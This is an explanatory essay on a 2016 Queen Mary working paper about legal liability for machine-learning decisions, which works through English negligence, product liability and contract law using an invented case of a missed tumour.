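# "Responsibility, Autonomy and Accountability: Legal Liability for Machine Learning" by Chris Reed, Elizabeth Kennedy and Sara Nogueira Silva (2016)

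## What does the paper ask, and why was it written in 2016?

"Responsibility, Autonomy and Accountability: Legal Liability for Machine Learning" is a working paper in law by Chris Reed, Elizabeth Kennedy and Sara Nogueira Silva. It dates from October 2016 and is number 243/2016 in Queen Mary University of London's Legal Studies Research Paper series. It is about who should be legally liable when software that has learned from data makes a decision that harms someone. For example, a bank's software might wrongly refuse a loan, a car's might misjudge a junction, or a hospital's might miss a disease. Courts had long dealt with people who made such mistakes, but in 2016 they had almost no experience of cases in which no person had made the decision or even written the rule behind it.

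Reed, Kennedy and Silva answer that existing law can deal with most of these cases and that legislators should step in only where the risks are high. Queen Mary University of London set out the findings in *Cloud Legal Project*, a case study for the national exercise that grades British university research. The case study treats the 2016 paper and a 2018 article by Reed as one body of work. According to the case study, a general regulatory framework for AI is undesirable because it would stifle the technology. It describes existing liability laws as adequate for low-risk decisions, but says high-risk uses need technology-specific rules to settle who is responsible.

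The case study is less clear on transparency. One passage describes the research as mandating transparency, without limiting where the mandate applies. A later passage limits it to high-risk uses. The narrower version fits better with *How should we regulate artificial intelligence?* (2018), in which Reed reserves the most demanding kind of explanation for a limited set of cases.

The full text of the 2016 paper was not available, so this account leaves out its chapter-by-chapter structure and exact wording. It is based on the case study, Queen Mary's publication records, a report of a lecture Reed gave in Singapore, and the 2018 article. Points supported only by the lecture or the article are Reed's own, and Kennedy and Silva may not have agreed with them.

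### The research centre, the authors and the Singapore lecture

Reed and two colleagues at Queen Mary, Christopher Millard and Ian Walden, launched the Cloud Legal Project in 2009 to study the law of cloud computing, the renting of computing power and storage over the internet. Its funders included Microsoft, Hewlett Packard and the European Commission. The project later joined the University of Cambridge's Computer Laboratory and Centre for Science and Policy in the Microsoft Cloud Computing Research Centre, where lawyers and computer scientists worked on the same problems. Donations from Microsoft funded the centre, which had no single location.

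Machine learning was the theme of the centre's third annual symposium, an invitation-only meeting at Queens' College, Cambridge, on 8 and 9 September 2016. The programme notice, Centre for Science and Policy's *Microsoft Cloud Computing Research Centre Third Annual Symposium* (2016), listed two legal questions for participants, one about using machine learning on personal data under European rules and the other about the issues of "liability and autonomy" that arise when machines decide in place of humans. Queen Mary University of London's 2016 list of law working papers includes a paper on each. Dimitra Kamarinou, Millard and the Cambridge computer scientist Jatinder Singh wrote number 247, "Machine Learning with Personal Data", and Reed, Kennedy and Silva wrote number 243. Reed's staff page, Queen Mary University of London's *Professor Chris Reed, BA (Keele), LLM (London)*, dates number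 243 to 17 October, just over five weeks after the meeting. Both papers probably grew out of the symposium or its preparation.

Readers should know about Microsoft's funding because the company builds and sells learning systems and would be a likely defendant if producers had to pay for the harm they cause. The finding that general regulation would stifle the technology suits Microsoft, though the demand for specific rules and for transparency in high-risk uses suits it less. The centre described itself as independent, and the record contains no sign that Microsoft shaped the conclusions.

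Reed was the most senior of the three authors. He had been at Queen Mary since 1987, was its Professor of Electronic Commerce Law, and had taken part in research that led to the EU directives on electronic signatures and electronic commerce. He had also written for years about how technology law goes wrong, in articles such as "The Law of Unintended Consequences" (2007) and "How to Make Bad Law: Lessons from Cyberspace" (2010). His caution about early regulation predated his work on AI. Kennedy was a researcher at Queen Mary in 2015 and 2016. Silva was first author of a 2015 article with Reed on relative anonymity in cyberspace.

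That autumn Reed was also visiting Jones Day Professor of Commercial Law at Singapore Management University, where he gave a public lecture called "Taming the Machine? Liability and Responsibility for Machine Learning Technology". The university counted more than 220 people in the audience, from law firms, banks, technology and telecommunications companies and universities. The subject was topical in Singapore, where a test of driverless cars had just stopped after an accident that injured nobody.

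Reed opened by saying, "This is not an area where we have any answers". He still wanted lawyers to get involved early, because people call for regulation whenever a new technology appears, and a regime designed by legislators who don't yet understand the technology can turn out to be wrong and become entrenched. Machines will also make incorrect decisions, some of them costly, and somebody will want compensation. Finally, a machine can work correctly and still make a wrong decision. Facebook's software, for example, may apply its criteria for a news feed exactly as intended and still hide a post in a way that discriminates by race, sex or religion. Reed asked whether the law should only compensate people afterwards in such a case or whether designers should deal with the problem from the start.

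In his Singapore lecture, Reed argued for going slowly because "we don't know what it is we're regulating". He gave the same reason in 2018, when he judged it too early for a general system of AI regulation. Queen Mary's case study gives a different reason, which is that general regulation would hold back the technology. That concern could last indefinitely, whereas Reed's argument weakens as people learn more about the technology. Whether the 2016 advice still applies therefore depends on which reason mattered more.

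Elizabeth Cole, a partner at the law firm Jones Day, replied to the lecture with a harder case. Suppose a car that learns for itself can save itself only by hitting somebody on the pavement. Is the manufacturer responsible because it put the car on the road, even though nobody there programmed it to do that? The example is fanciful, but it isolates the legal difficulty. Cole also cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2023 machines, or less skilled workers helped by machines, would replace a third of highly skilled work. Nothing on that scale had happened by then, but such forecasts help explain the urgency lawyers felt in 2016.

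In February 2016, the British innovation foundation Nesta brought computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists together to discuss decisions by algorithm. Armstrong (2016), in *Computer says no*, reported that responsibility for failures was becoming more important and harder to assign. The following spring, a lawyer's article published by the Society for Computers and Law, *Reasonable Skill and Care in the Age of Machine Learning* (2017), left the legal problems of fully autonomous AI to the future but described machine learning as already "heavily deployed in numerous industries". Learning systems were therefore common enough to do harm, but lawyers had almost no judgments about them to work from. Reed took the research to a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence in September 2017, and the committee drew on his evidence in its report the next year.

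### How a learning system differs from a programmed one

In an ordinary program, a programmer writes the rules, such as one that flags every bright spot wider than eight millimetres on a lung scan. A rule may be bad, but anyone can read it, and if it fails, an investigator can find the line of code at fault and ask its author why it was there.

A learning system is software whose decision rules come from data. To build one that detects tumours in scans, engineers collect many thousands of old scans that doctors have already marked as showing a tumour or not. The software starts with more or less arbitrary numerical settings. It computes an answer for a scan, compares it with the doctor's mark, and adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions the settings give good answers on the old scans, and the engineers then test them on scans that were not used in training.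 *From Automation to Autonomous Systems*, a study of the law of automated decisions, treats the algorithm's ability to define or modify the decision rules as the crucial step away from older automation. People still choose the training data, the measure of error and when to stop, but they don't choose what the system will report about a particular patient.

Two properties of such systems, autonomy and opacity, cause most of the legal trouble. Autonomy means that the system produces its output without a person directing it, and often without a person checking it. Opacity means that it is difficult to explain, in terms a person can follow, why the system gave a particular output. An engineer can print out every setting of a neural network, a learning system made of layers of simple linked calculations, and still not know why it gave that output, because the settings are millions of numbers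 and no single one stands for a reason. Some learning systems are much easier to follow, such as a short learned checklist of yes-or-no questions, which can be as readable as a rule written by a person.

Judges developed the law of liability to deal with human decisions. When a doctor misses a tumour, the patient's lawyers can ask what the doctor saw, what she made of it and what a competent colleague would have done. A learning system cannot give evidence, and it cannot be a defendant because AI has no legal personality in English law. According to Society for Computers and Law's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*, a group of lawyers and judges that advises on English law and new technology started from the premise that courts must therefore use ordinary principles to place liability on a legal person, which can be a company or public body as well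 as an individual. Those who might be liable are all at some distance from the decision. The producer, who develops or manufactures the system, may never have heard of the patient, and the user, who puts the system to work, may not know how it reaches its results.

The difficulty remains, although the technology has changed since 2016. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a study of American negligence law, Abungu (2026) expects developers of AI agents to argue that nobody could have foreseen a given injury because the chain of events behind it was new or too complex. On the general question, English lawyers have stayed close to the position that Queen Mary attributes to its researchers. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the taskforce, in a later legal statement, found the common law, which judges develop case by case, flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. The law firm's headline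 included the words "no caselaw", and lawyers still reason by analogy, as Reed and his co-authors had to.

Responsibility, autonomy and accountability, the three terms that open the paper's title, have different meanings in ordinary legal usage. Responsibility is about who must answer for an outcome, and legal liability usually follows from it. Autonomy describes the machine and makes responsibility hard to assign. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to somebody entitled to ask. A hospital may have to tell a patient frankly what went wrong even if it owes her no money, while a manufacturer may have to pay under a statute without explaining anything. Greater autonomy makes both duties harder to carry out because the person who has to answer knows less about how the decision was made.

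### A missed tumour

We can use an invented case to compare the different parts of the law. A hospital buys a scan-reading system from its producer. The system learned from old scans, as described above, and performs well on average. A patient with a tumour comes in for a scan. The system reports nothing abnormal, and the hospital relies on the report and sends her home. When another doctor later finds the tumour, nobody can explain why the system missed it. The tumour has grown by then, and her chances are worse than they would have been with prompt treatment.

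Radiologists have worried about who is liable when AI makes a mistake. *The ethical adoption of artificial intelligence in radiology* describes a missed tumour and asks whether the company, the hospital or the radiologist will be liable. It suggests that companies which profit from AI should share the liability, so that a patient could recover the full sum from any of those at fault, but concedes that this might be hard to administer. It also suggests a fund, paid into by approved AI companies, that would pay fixed amounts for proven errors. PHG Foundation's *Legal liability for machine learning in healthcare* (2024) questions whether a clinician who interprets the output with due care should be liable for a malfunction in the system.

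Under present law, the patient and the hospital have to fit their complaints into older categories. One is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care towards someone who was owed it. The patient would have to prove that the hospital or the producer was careless and that this made her worse off.

Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove fault. She must still show that she suffered harm and what caused it, but a defendant can lose even after taking every sensible precaution.

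Product liability here means a producer's strict statutory liability for harm caused by a defective product. The British statute is the Consumer Protection Act 1987. A claim under it would depend on whether the scan-reading system counts as a product and was defective, and the patient would not need to show that its makers were careless.

Contract law enforces the promises parties make to each other. If the producer promised the hospital a certain level of accuracy and the system falls short, the hospital can claim for its loss, often without proving carelessness. The patient made no agreement with the producer, so she normally can't rely directly on the promises in the purchase contract. Her natural starting point for a claim against the hospital itself is negligence.

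## Can negligence law handle a decision that a machine learned to make?

Reed, Kennedy and Silva concluded that existing law could be relied on only for low-risk decisions. Queen Mary University of London reports this conclusion for liability law as a whole, but doesn't define low risk or give separate findings on the elements of negligence. A missed tumour can kill, so they would presumably have counted a scan-reading system as high-risk. Such a system is still a good example for testing the limits of negligence law, because English lawyers have since worked through much the same case.

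A claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it by doing less than a reasonable person in that position would have done, and so caused her harm of a foreseeable kind. She must show that each point is more likely than not. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce applied this test to AI in its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, published for consultation in January 2026 and completed in July. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement, and their *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* deals only with harm that nobody caused deliberately. According to A&O Shearman, they found no conceptual reason why negligence could not apply to AI, though they expected results to depend heavily on the facts.

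### The patient against the hospital

The patient can easily establish a duty of care, because hospitals owe their patients reasonable care even when they use software. The Taskforce gives the example of a radiologist, who owes the patient the same duty whether she reads the scan by eye or with AI.

The main authority on breach is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), in which the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would accept what he did as proper. The House of Lords added in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) that the accepted practice must also withstand logical analysis. The patient therefore has to challenge something a person decided, such as buying this system or sending her home on its report alone, which she can do without knowing what went on inside the network. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce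 thinks a professional is likely to be negligent if they rely on a new or untested system without first investigating it, or fail to oversee its outputs. Nobody at the hospital checked the report, so the patient's case on breach looks strong.

If a doctor had looked at the scan and agreed with the system, the claim would depend on whether a competent doctor could have missed the tumour too. PHG Foundation describes a similar case, in which prescribing software misses a dangerous drug interaction. The clinician remains at fault for any foreseeable injury, because the clinician made the decision to prescribe. That is hard on a doctor whose software is usually better than she is at the task she has to check. As the system becomes more reliable, her check becomes more of a formality, and she will be least alert when a rare error occurs.

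A hospital can also be careless in not using a system. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) gives the Taskforce's example of a radiologist who does not use a system that is highly effective at finding cancers and available at reasonable cost. Under *Bolam*, a radiologist who reads scans unaided has a defence as long as a responsible body of radiologists still does the same, unless a court finds the practice illogical.

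*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a March 2026 article, argues that a doctor is not automatically negligent for not following a machine that outperforms the average physician. A doctor has to act on what a human can reasonably understand, and she can't tell from a better average score whether the machine is right about the patient in front of her. That seems correct as law, but it may not reassure a doctor who overrules the machine and turns out to be wrong, since the hospital's records will show the warning she rejected.

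A patient with a good case on breach may still lose on causation. The usual test is whether she would have escaped the harm but for the breach. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee* (1969), a casualty doctor carelessly turned away a man who had drunk tea containing arsenic, and his widow lost because prompt treatment would not have saved him. The patient has to show that a careful reader of her scan would have spotted the tumour. Experts can test this by reading the old scan, preferably mixed in with others so that they don't know what they are looking for.

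She then has to show that earlier treatment would probably have cured her. In the closest precedent, *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly dismissed a lump as harmless, and the delay cut the patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim for the lost chance, by three to two, because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. So if prompt treatment would have given our patient a 70% chance of a cure, and she can no longer be cured, she can recover full damages. If the chance was 45%, she gets nothing for losing it, although she may still claim for extra pain or harsher treatment. She would face the same obstacle if a human radiologist had missed her tumour.

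The final text of the Taskforce's statement gives her another route, which the January draft did not discuss. Some duties are non-delegable, so whoever owes them is liable if a contractor fails to perform them properly. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law part 2*, connect this with *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which the Supreme Court held that a school could be liable for negligence at a swimming lesson run by a contractor. An NHS trust could likewise be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool even if it had taken all reasonable care itself, and it could then seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

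This would help patients a good deal, because they could sue the hospital instead of a software company they have never dealt with. But *Woodland* was about people who performed the defendant's task, and a hospital might reply that it had merely bought equipment. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959) the House of Lords refused to make an employer liable for a hidden defect in a tool from a reputable supplier. Parliament reversed that result in 1969, but only for employees. A system that reads scans with nobody checking is arguably closer to a contractor than to a hand tool. Even then, *Woodland* makes the hospital liable only for the contractor's negligence, so somebody must still have been negligent.

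### The patient against the producer

A producer's duty to a stranger goes back to *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which the House of Lords held that a ginger beer manufacturer owed a duty of care to a woman who said she had found a snail in a bottle that a friend bought for her. *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), a case about investors who relied on a company's audited accounts, set out the usual test for new situations. Harm must be foreseeable, the parties' relationship must be close enough, and imposing a duty must be fair, just and reasonable. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), decided after the paper was published, the Supreme Court told judges not to apply this test afresh in every case but to start from settled duties and extend them by analogy.

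The ginger beer analogy is good but incomplete. The manufacturer in *Donoghue* sold a sealed bottle that nobody would inspect before the customer drank from it, whereas a producer of scan-reading software can say that it expected a radiologist to check its output. Under the Taskforce's test, as A&O Shearman sets it out, the developer of a narrow application may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to contain errors that radiologists would find difficult to detect and that would cause harm. A producer that sold its system to work without a radiologist would be in an even weaker position.

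Developers further up the supply chain face less risk of liability. A scan reader might run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other companies build into their products. The Taskforce thinks the foundation model's developer is unlikely to owe a duty for uses that it could not foresee or that others had not tested enough. But an application developer that issues updates to deal with known risks may be more likely to have taken on a duty. A&O Shearman doubts that this would lead many developers to leave faults alone, since failing to update could itself be careless and makes an injury more likely.

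Breach is much harder to prove against a producer than against the hospital. The relevant choices are the ones people made in building the system, such as which scans to train it on, how to test it and what to tell the buyer. Suppose the producer trained it almost entirely on images from one make of scanner and sold it, without a warning, to a hospital that used another. A court could recognise that as careless without understanding how the network works. But the patient has to find out about it, and the evidence is in the producer's files. The court also has no long professional tradition to draw on when deciding how much testing is enough. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* notes the difficulty of judging a programmer's care and of foreseeing how an AI system will fail.

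Foreseeability is less of an obstacle to a claim over a missed tumour than it may seem. Under English law, the defendant must have been able to foresee the kind of harm, and the exact way it came about matters much less. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole and a boy was badly burned in an unforeseeable explosion. He won because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children might play with them. The producer of a system that reads scans can't predict which tumours the system will miss, or why, but knows that it will miss some and that patients will suffer. Pinsent Masons quotes the Taskforce as thinking it highly likely that a developer or user would be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

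A tool with one job therefore gives its developer little basis for arguing that the chain of events was too new or complex to foresee, which is the argument Abungu expects from developers in America. The argument is stronger for AI agents, which take a general instruction and choose the intermediate steps themselves. An agent asked to tidy up a hospital's appointment system might do a kind of harm that nobody had thought of.

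To prove that the producer's negligence caused her harm, the patient must show that a carefully developed system would have found this tumour and that the hospital would then have treated her in time. If her complaint is about the training data, the direct way to test it is to train another version on better data and give it her scan. The producer could do this, but few patients could pay for it.

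### When nobody can say why the system erred

The main objection to relying on negligence is that a patient can't prove fault if nobody knows why the system went wrong. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) examined hypothetical accidents involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. They concluded that opacity and unpredictability could make causation so difficult to prove that lawmakers should lighten the victim's burden of proof.

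The objection confuses explaining the network's output with explaining what a person did wrong. The patient has to identify a careless act by a person, such as the hospital's failure to check, and she can sometimes do that without learning why the network produced its output. She also does not always have to rely on what the producer chooses to reveal. English courts can order a party to disclose relevant documents, and experts can rerun the system on altered scans. Reed relied on this sort of after-the-event analysis in 2018, when he argued that current law could work in most cases if producers explained their systems' decisions well enough.

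Courts can also infer fault from the accident itself. In *Scott v London and St Katherine Docks* (1865), bags of sugar fell on a customs officer outside a warehouse. The court held that an accident is evidence of negligence if its cause was under the defendant's control and such accidents do not ordinarily happen when people take care. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, applies the American version to robots. He argues that a claimant need not identify a faulty line of code, because modern machines log so much data that the record of an accident can be evidence of who was at fault.

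Casey's argument works best for accidents that should almost never happen, such as a car driving into a stationary lorry, but missed tumours happen even when everyone is careful. Suppose, to use invented figures, that carefully built systems miss 5 tumours in 100, carelessly built ones miss 15, and one system in ten is carelessly built. Of 1,000 tumours, the carefully built systems would read 900 and miss 45, while the others would read 100 and miss 15. Only a quarter of the 60 missed tumours would then involve a careless producer, well short of the "more likely than not" that the patient must prove. A carefully built system would also have missed about 5 of those 15. One missed tumour is therefore weak evidence of negligence, and the patient needs more, such as evidence that the system does much worse on this hospital's scanners than the producer claimed.

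*Grant v Australian Knitting Mills* (1936) is sometimes a better precedent for the claimant. A man developed a skin disease from chemicals left in new woollen underwear, and the Privy Council inferred that somebody in the factory had been careless, even though the manufacturer gave evidence that its process was sound. That reasoning would fit a corrupted file or a botched update, but not an ordinary statistical error, which a system can make even if nothing went wrong when it was built.

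Missing records can help a claimant. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had failed to measure the noise on its ships, and the Court of Appeal said that judges should view a claimant's evidence favourably when such a failure has left the claimant short of proof. The Taskforce suggests a similar approach to defendants in AI cases whose failure to keep information adds to the uncertainty, which would make it legally risky for a producer to keep no logs.

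The most generous rule comes from *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and there was no scientific way to establish whose dust had caused a worker's cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. According to Mills & Reeve, the Taskforce sees no reason why courts could not use this approach for AI harms where the ordinary test is unworkable. It takes the same view of a separate rule about defendants who each contribute to a single harm.

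*Fairchild* doesn't resolve the objection about fault. The employers there had already breached their duties, and the only difficulty was proving causation, so the case doesn't help a patient who can't show that anyone was careless. It might help if two negligent producers' systems had both processed her scan and nobody could tell which system's error caused the harm. Courts have also kept the exception narrow, and in *Gregg v Scott* the House of Lords declined to extend it to a delayed diagnosis.

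### The Taskforce's optimism and its critics

The Taskforce went further than the 2016 paper, since it trusted the common law to deal with AI harm in general. They differ partly because they had different tasks. The Taskforce set out to state the law and proposed no reform, so it did not have to ask whether the results were good enough for high-risk uses. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group behind the statement and admires it, describes the Taskforce in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* as an industry-led body charged with promoting the use of English law for technology. Such a body was never very likely to report that English law had failed. Matthew Lavy, one of the drafters, had been less sure in 2017, when he wrote in an article for the Society for Computers and Law that some questions about autonomous AI might ultimately need legislation.

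The statement is also more qualified than its headline, and it does not bind any court. The Taskforce accepts that opacity may make it hard to establish why a system produced a result, though it regards the problem as no worse than in other difficult cases. It also accepts that, at higher levels of autonomy, courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable unless tort law develops. Such autonomy was still in the future when Reed lectured in 2016, but agents now work for long stretches with little supervision.

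Parliamentary committees have been harder to convince. According to New Law Journal's *How to sue a robot?* (2018), the Lords committee that heard Reed's evidence thought it unclear whether existing liability law would be enough. There were also worries about the cost of getting answers from designers in other countries. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published two months after the Taskforce's statement, was much more pessimistic. The committee found that gaps in the law would leave some people harmed by AI without redress, and objected that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to prevent the harm. In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) also listed liability and redress as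 gaps.

The committees and the Taskforce can both be right, because they are asking different questions. Negligence law can decide every version of the scan case, but sometimes it leaves the patient to bear the loss. If the producer tested its system properly, the hospital supervised it properly and it still missed her tumour, nobody was negligent and she has no claim in negligence. Better logs and rules of evidence more favourable to patients would not change that. A patient whose careful radiologist makes an excusable mistake is in the same position today, so the law would not treat her worse because a machine was involved. But one system can read scans for many hospitals and repeat the same excusable mistake in all of them, and its producer is paid for every scan. That is a reason to consider allowing claims without proof of fault.

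## When do product liability and contract give a better remedy?

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 already lets people claim against producers without proving fault. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that Parliament passed it to implement a 1985 European directive, at a time when nearly all dangerous products were physical objects.

Reed, Kennedy and Silva (2016) wrote that the law's function is to "allocate responsibility for that causal element to some person" and then to ask whether the nature of that responsibility makes the person liable. Padovan, Martins and Reed (2022) quote that passage in *Black is the new orange* and add an example in which a door lock with face recognition mistakes a burglar for the owner and lets him in, and he robs the house and sets fire to it. They argue that in English law it is usually enough for the owner to show that the lock did not work as it should have.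 It does not matter why it failed or whether anyone could have prevented the failure.

If the same were true of the scan reader, the patient would avoid the hardest part of her negligence claim against its producer. But her case is harder than the lock owner's, and she may not be able to use the Act at all.

### Is the scan reader a product?

The Act defines a product as goods or electricity, including a component of another product. It therefore covers a network that the producer built into a new scanner, but probably not one that the hospital reaches over the internet. In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers* (1996), Sir Iain Glidewell said that a disk counts as goods but the program on it does not. His remark didn't decide the case, and it concerned other statutes, but most lawyers have followed it. Mills & Reeve report that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce also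 expects pure software and AI supplied as a service to fall outside the Act.

So the patient's rights may depend on how the hospital received the software. That makes no sense in terms of safety, since the network would miss the same tumour either way. She has some room to argue that pure software counts as a product. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes its status as still contested, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice treated downloaded software as goods under a different law, on commercial agents.

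Product liability can be difficult to apply even to a physical product if the harm comes from the information it gives. In *VI v Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so suffered a skin reaction. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The producer of a machine that reads scans could argue that it also only gave wrong information, but such a machine is more like a thermometer than a newspaper, and a thermometer that reads two degrees low is surely defective.

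### Is one missed tumour a defect?

A product is defective under the Act if it is less safe than "persons generally are entitled to expect". The court considers the producer's marketing and warnings, the uses the producer could expect, and the date of supply. A missed tumour is much weaker evidence of a defect than the lock's failure in the burglary, because people can expect a lock to keep strangers out but can't expect a scan reader to find every tumour, since no reader does.

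The most helpful precedent for claimants is *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Patients who caught hepatitis C from transfusions won, although no test at the time could show which bags carried the virus. The judge held that the public was entitled to expect uninfected blood, and that each infected bag differed from the product the authority meant to supply. But every copy of a network is the same, so our patient must show that the design itself is less safe than it should be.

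Whether a machine learning scan reader is defective will probably depend on statistics, as it did in litigation over metal hip joints. The claimants in *Gee v DePuy* (2018) and *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics* (2022) lost because they could not show that their implants were less safe than the public was entitled to expect, and evidence on failure rates was central in both cases. If comparable scan readers miss 5 tumours in 100 and the one used on a patient misses 15, that would be good evidence of a defect, and the patient would not have to prove that the producer built it carelessly.

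She would still have to connect the defect to her own injury. The Act covers only damage that a defect wholly or partly caused, although Padovan and colleagues leave causation out of their list of what English law requires for strict liability. On those figures, comparable systems would have caught about two in three of the tumours that this one missed, which may be enough. If it missed 9 in 100, they would have caught only four in nine of those, and the figures alone would not be enough. Running her scan through several comparable systems would give better evidence. As in negligence, she must then prove that earlier treatment would have helped.

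*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* suggests that product liability is most promising where a system makes systematic errors, so that it is more likely to misclassify some identifiable type of patient. For example, a system that misses 5 tumours in 100 overall might miss 30 in 100 on scans from one make of machine. A patient scanned on that machine would have a much stronger claim than the overall miss rate would lead one to expect.

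Product liability is harder to apply to a system that keeps learning after sale, because the producer has a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. A scan reader that adjusts its settings using the hospital's own scans might work well on delivery and poorly a year later. The patient could argue that the defect was the system's capacity to learn the wrong thing, which was there from the start. That argument is convincing if the producer set no limits on the learning, but less so if the hospital gave the system mislabelled scans. A producer can avoid the argument by fixing the settings before sale and sending out updates, but an update is usually pure software, which may not count as a product.

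The Act also has a development risks defence, for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. In the blood case it failed because the authority knew that blood could carry the virus, even though it couldn't tell which bags did. A producer of scan readers likewise knows that they miss tumours, so the defence would probably fail there too, even if the system is opaque. It would be more useful for a kind of failure that no researcher had yet described. A producer that hadn't looked for a known weakness could not rely on it, because the test is what could have been discovered, not what the company knew.

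Even a successful claimant recovers only for death, personal injury and damage to private property, with a £275 threshold for property. Someone whose bank wrongly refuses a loan gets nothing under the Act, and a hospital can't use it to recover the price of a bad system. The right to claim also expires ten years after the producer supplied the product.

### What the supplier promised the hospital

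The hospital's own losses are mostly financial, so its contract with the supplier matters more. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce expects companies in the AI supply chain to settle liability among themselves mainly by contract.

Whether contract gives a better remedy depends largely on whether the supplier promised a result or only reasonable care. In *MT Højgaard v E.ON* (2017), a contractor carefully designed foundations for an offshore wind farm to a recognised standard, but the standard contained a serious error and the foundations began to fail. The contractor would have won if it had promised only to take care, but its contract also required a design life of twenty years, so the Supreme Court held it liable.

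Where the contract doesn't cover the point, statute adds some promises. A business that sells goods promises that they are of satisfactory quality and fit for their purpose, and having taken care is no defence if they aren't. A business that provides a service promises only reasonable care and skill. An online subscription looks more like a service, so the hospital may again be worse off because it received nothing physical. Sir Iain Glidewell thought that courts could imply a promise of fitness into a software contract anyway, but a hospital would be unwise to rely on that when buying a diagnostic system.

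The hospital should ask for a figure instead, such as a promise that the system will find 95% of tumours in the hospital's patients. One missed tumour doesn't break that promise. But if the hospital checks 400 confirmed tumours and finds that the system missed 60, the system found only 85%, and the hospital has a claim even if it doesn't know why the system missed them. The wording needs care because a supplier may prefer to promise 95% on its own test scans, and the system could achieve that while doing badly in this hospital.

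The hospital could then claim the cost of having doctors reread old scans and, in principle, the damages it had paid to the patient. Its own conduct may prevent this. In *Lambert v Lewis* (1982), a farmer went on using a trailer coupling after he knew it was broken, and the trailer came loose and caused a fatal accident. The House of Lords refused to let him pass his liability to the dealer who had sold him the coupling. The hospital's claim is helped by the fact that it didn't know its system was faulty. But if the instructions required a radiologist to check each report, the supplier would argue that the hospital had caused its own loss.

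Suppliers also use contract clauses to limit what they will pay. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, courts can strike out many of these clauses if they are unreasonable. In *St Albans*, faulty software led a council to overestimate its number of taxpayers and set its local tax too low. The council lost more than £1 million, but the supplier had capped its liability at £100,000, despite having £50 million of insurance. The court refused to enforce the cap. Judges are more willing to uphold these clauses between experienced businesses of similar strength, as the Court of Appeal did in the software dispute *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001).

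No business can exclude liability to the patient for death or injury caused by its negligence, and a producer can't contract out of the 1987 Act. But two businesses can largely agree which of them will finally bear the cost, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights thought developers were abusing this freedom. A&O Shearman describe a company that builds a scan reader on someone else's foundation model as part of a "squeezed middle", because it may owe the hospital money that it can't recover from the model's developer.

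These promises do not normally help the patient. Under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, she can enforce a contract between others if it gives her that right or contains a term meant to benefit her, unless the parties intended otherwise. But commercial suppliers routinely exclude the Act. An NHS patient has no contract with the hospital either, and although a private patient does, hospitals rarely promise more than reasonable care, so she would still have to prove negligence.

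### When should the law drop the fault requirement?

The 2016 paper's conclusion largely rules out a general rule of strict liability for learning systems, though strict liability could still be one of the special rules the paper recommends for high-risk uses. England has never had a general rule of strict liability. As Padovan and colleagues explain, it has separate categories instead.

Reed's 2018 article cites three older examples. The holder of a nuclear site licence is liable under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 for injury and damage from radioactive material. The keeper of a dangerous species of animal is liable under the Animals Act 1971, and the owner of an aircraft is liable under the Civil Aviation Act 1982 for damage to people and property on the ground. In each case somebody chose to bring a danger near people who had no say and could do little to protect themselves.

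Driverless cars fit this pattern fairly well, and Parliament legislated for them two years after the paper. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim. The insurer can recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The insurer can also reduce or refuse payment to policyholders who tampered with the software or failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety.

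The 2018 Act gives a fairly good answer to Elizabeth Cole's question about the car that saves itself by hitting somebody on the pavement. The victim can claim from the insurer without anyone first having to decide whether a programmer was to blame. Padovan and colleagues describe a similar accident, in which a human driver swerves at an automated car to see how it will react, and the car avoids him and hits a third person. They conclude that the human driver is responsible in negligence. Under the Act, the injured person could also claim from the car's insurer, because it is enough that the car partly caused the accident. The insurer would then have to pursue the other driver. Someone must still explain what happened, but by then the victim has been paid, and the dispute is between companies with engineers and lawyers.

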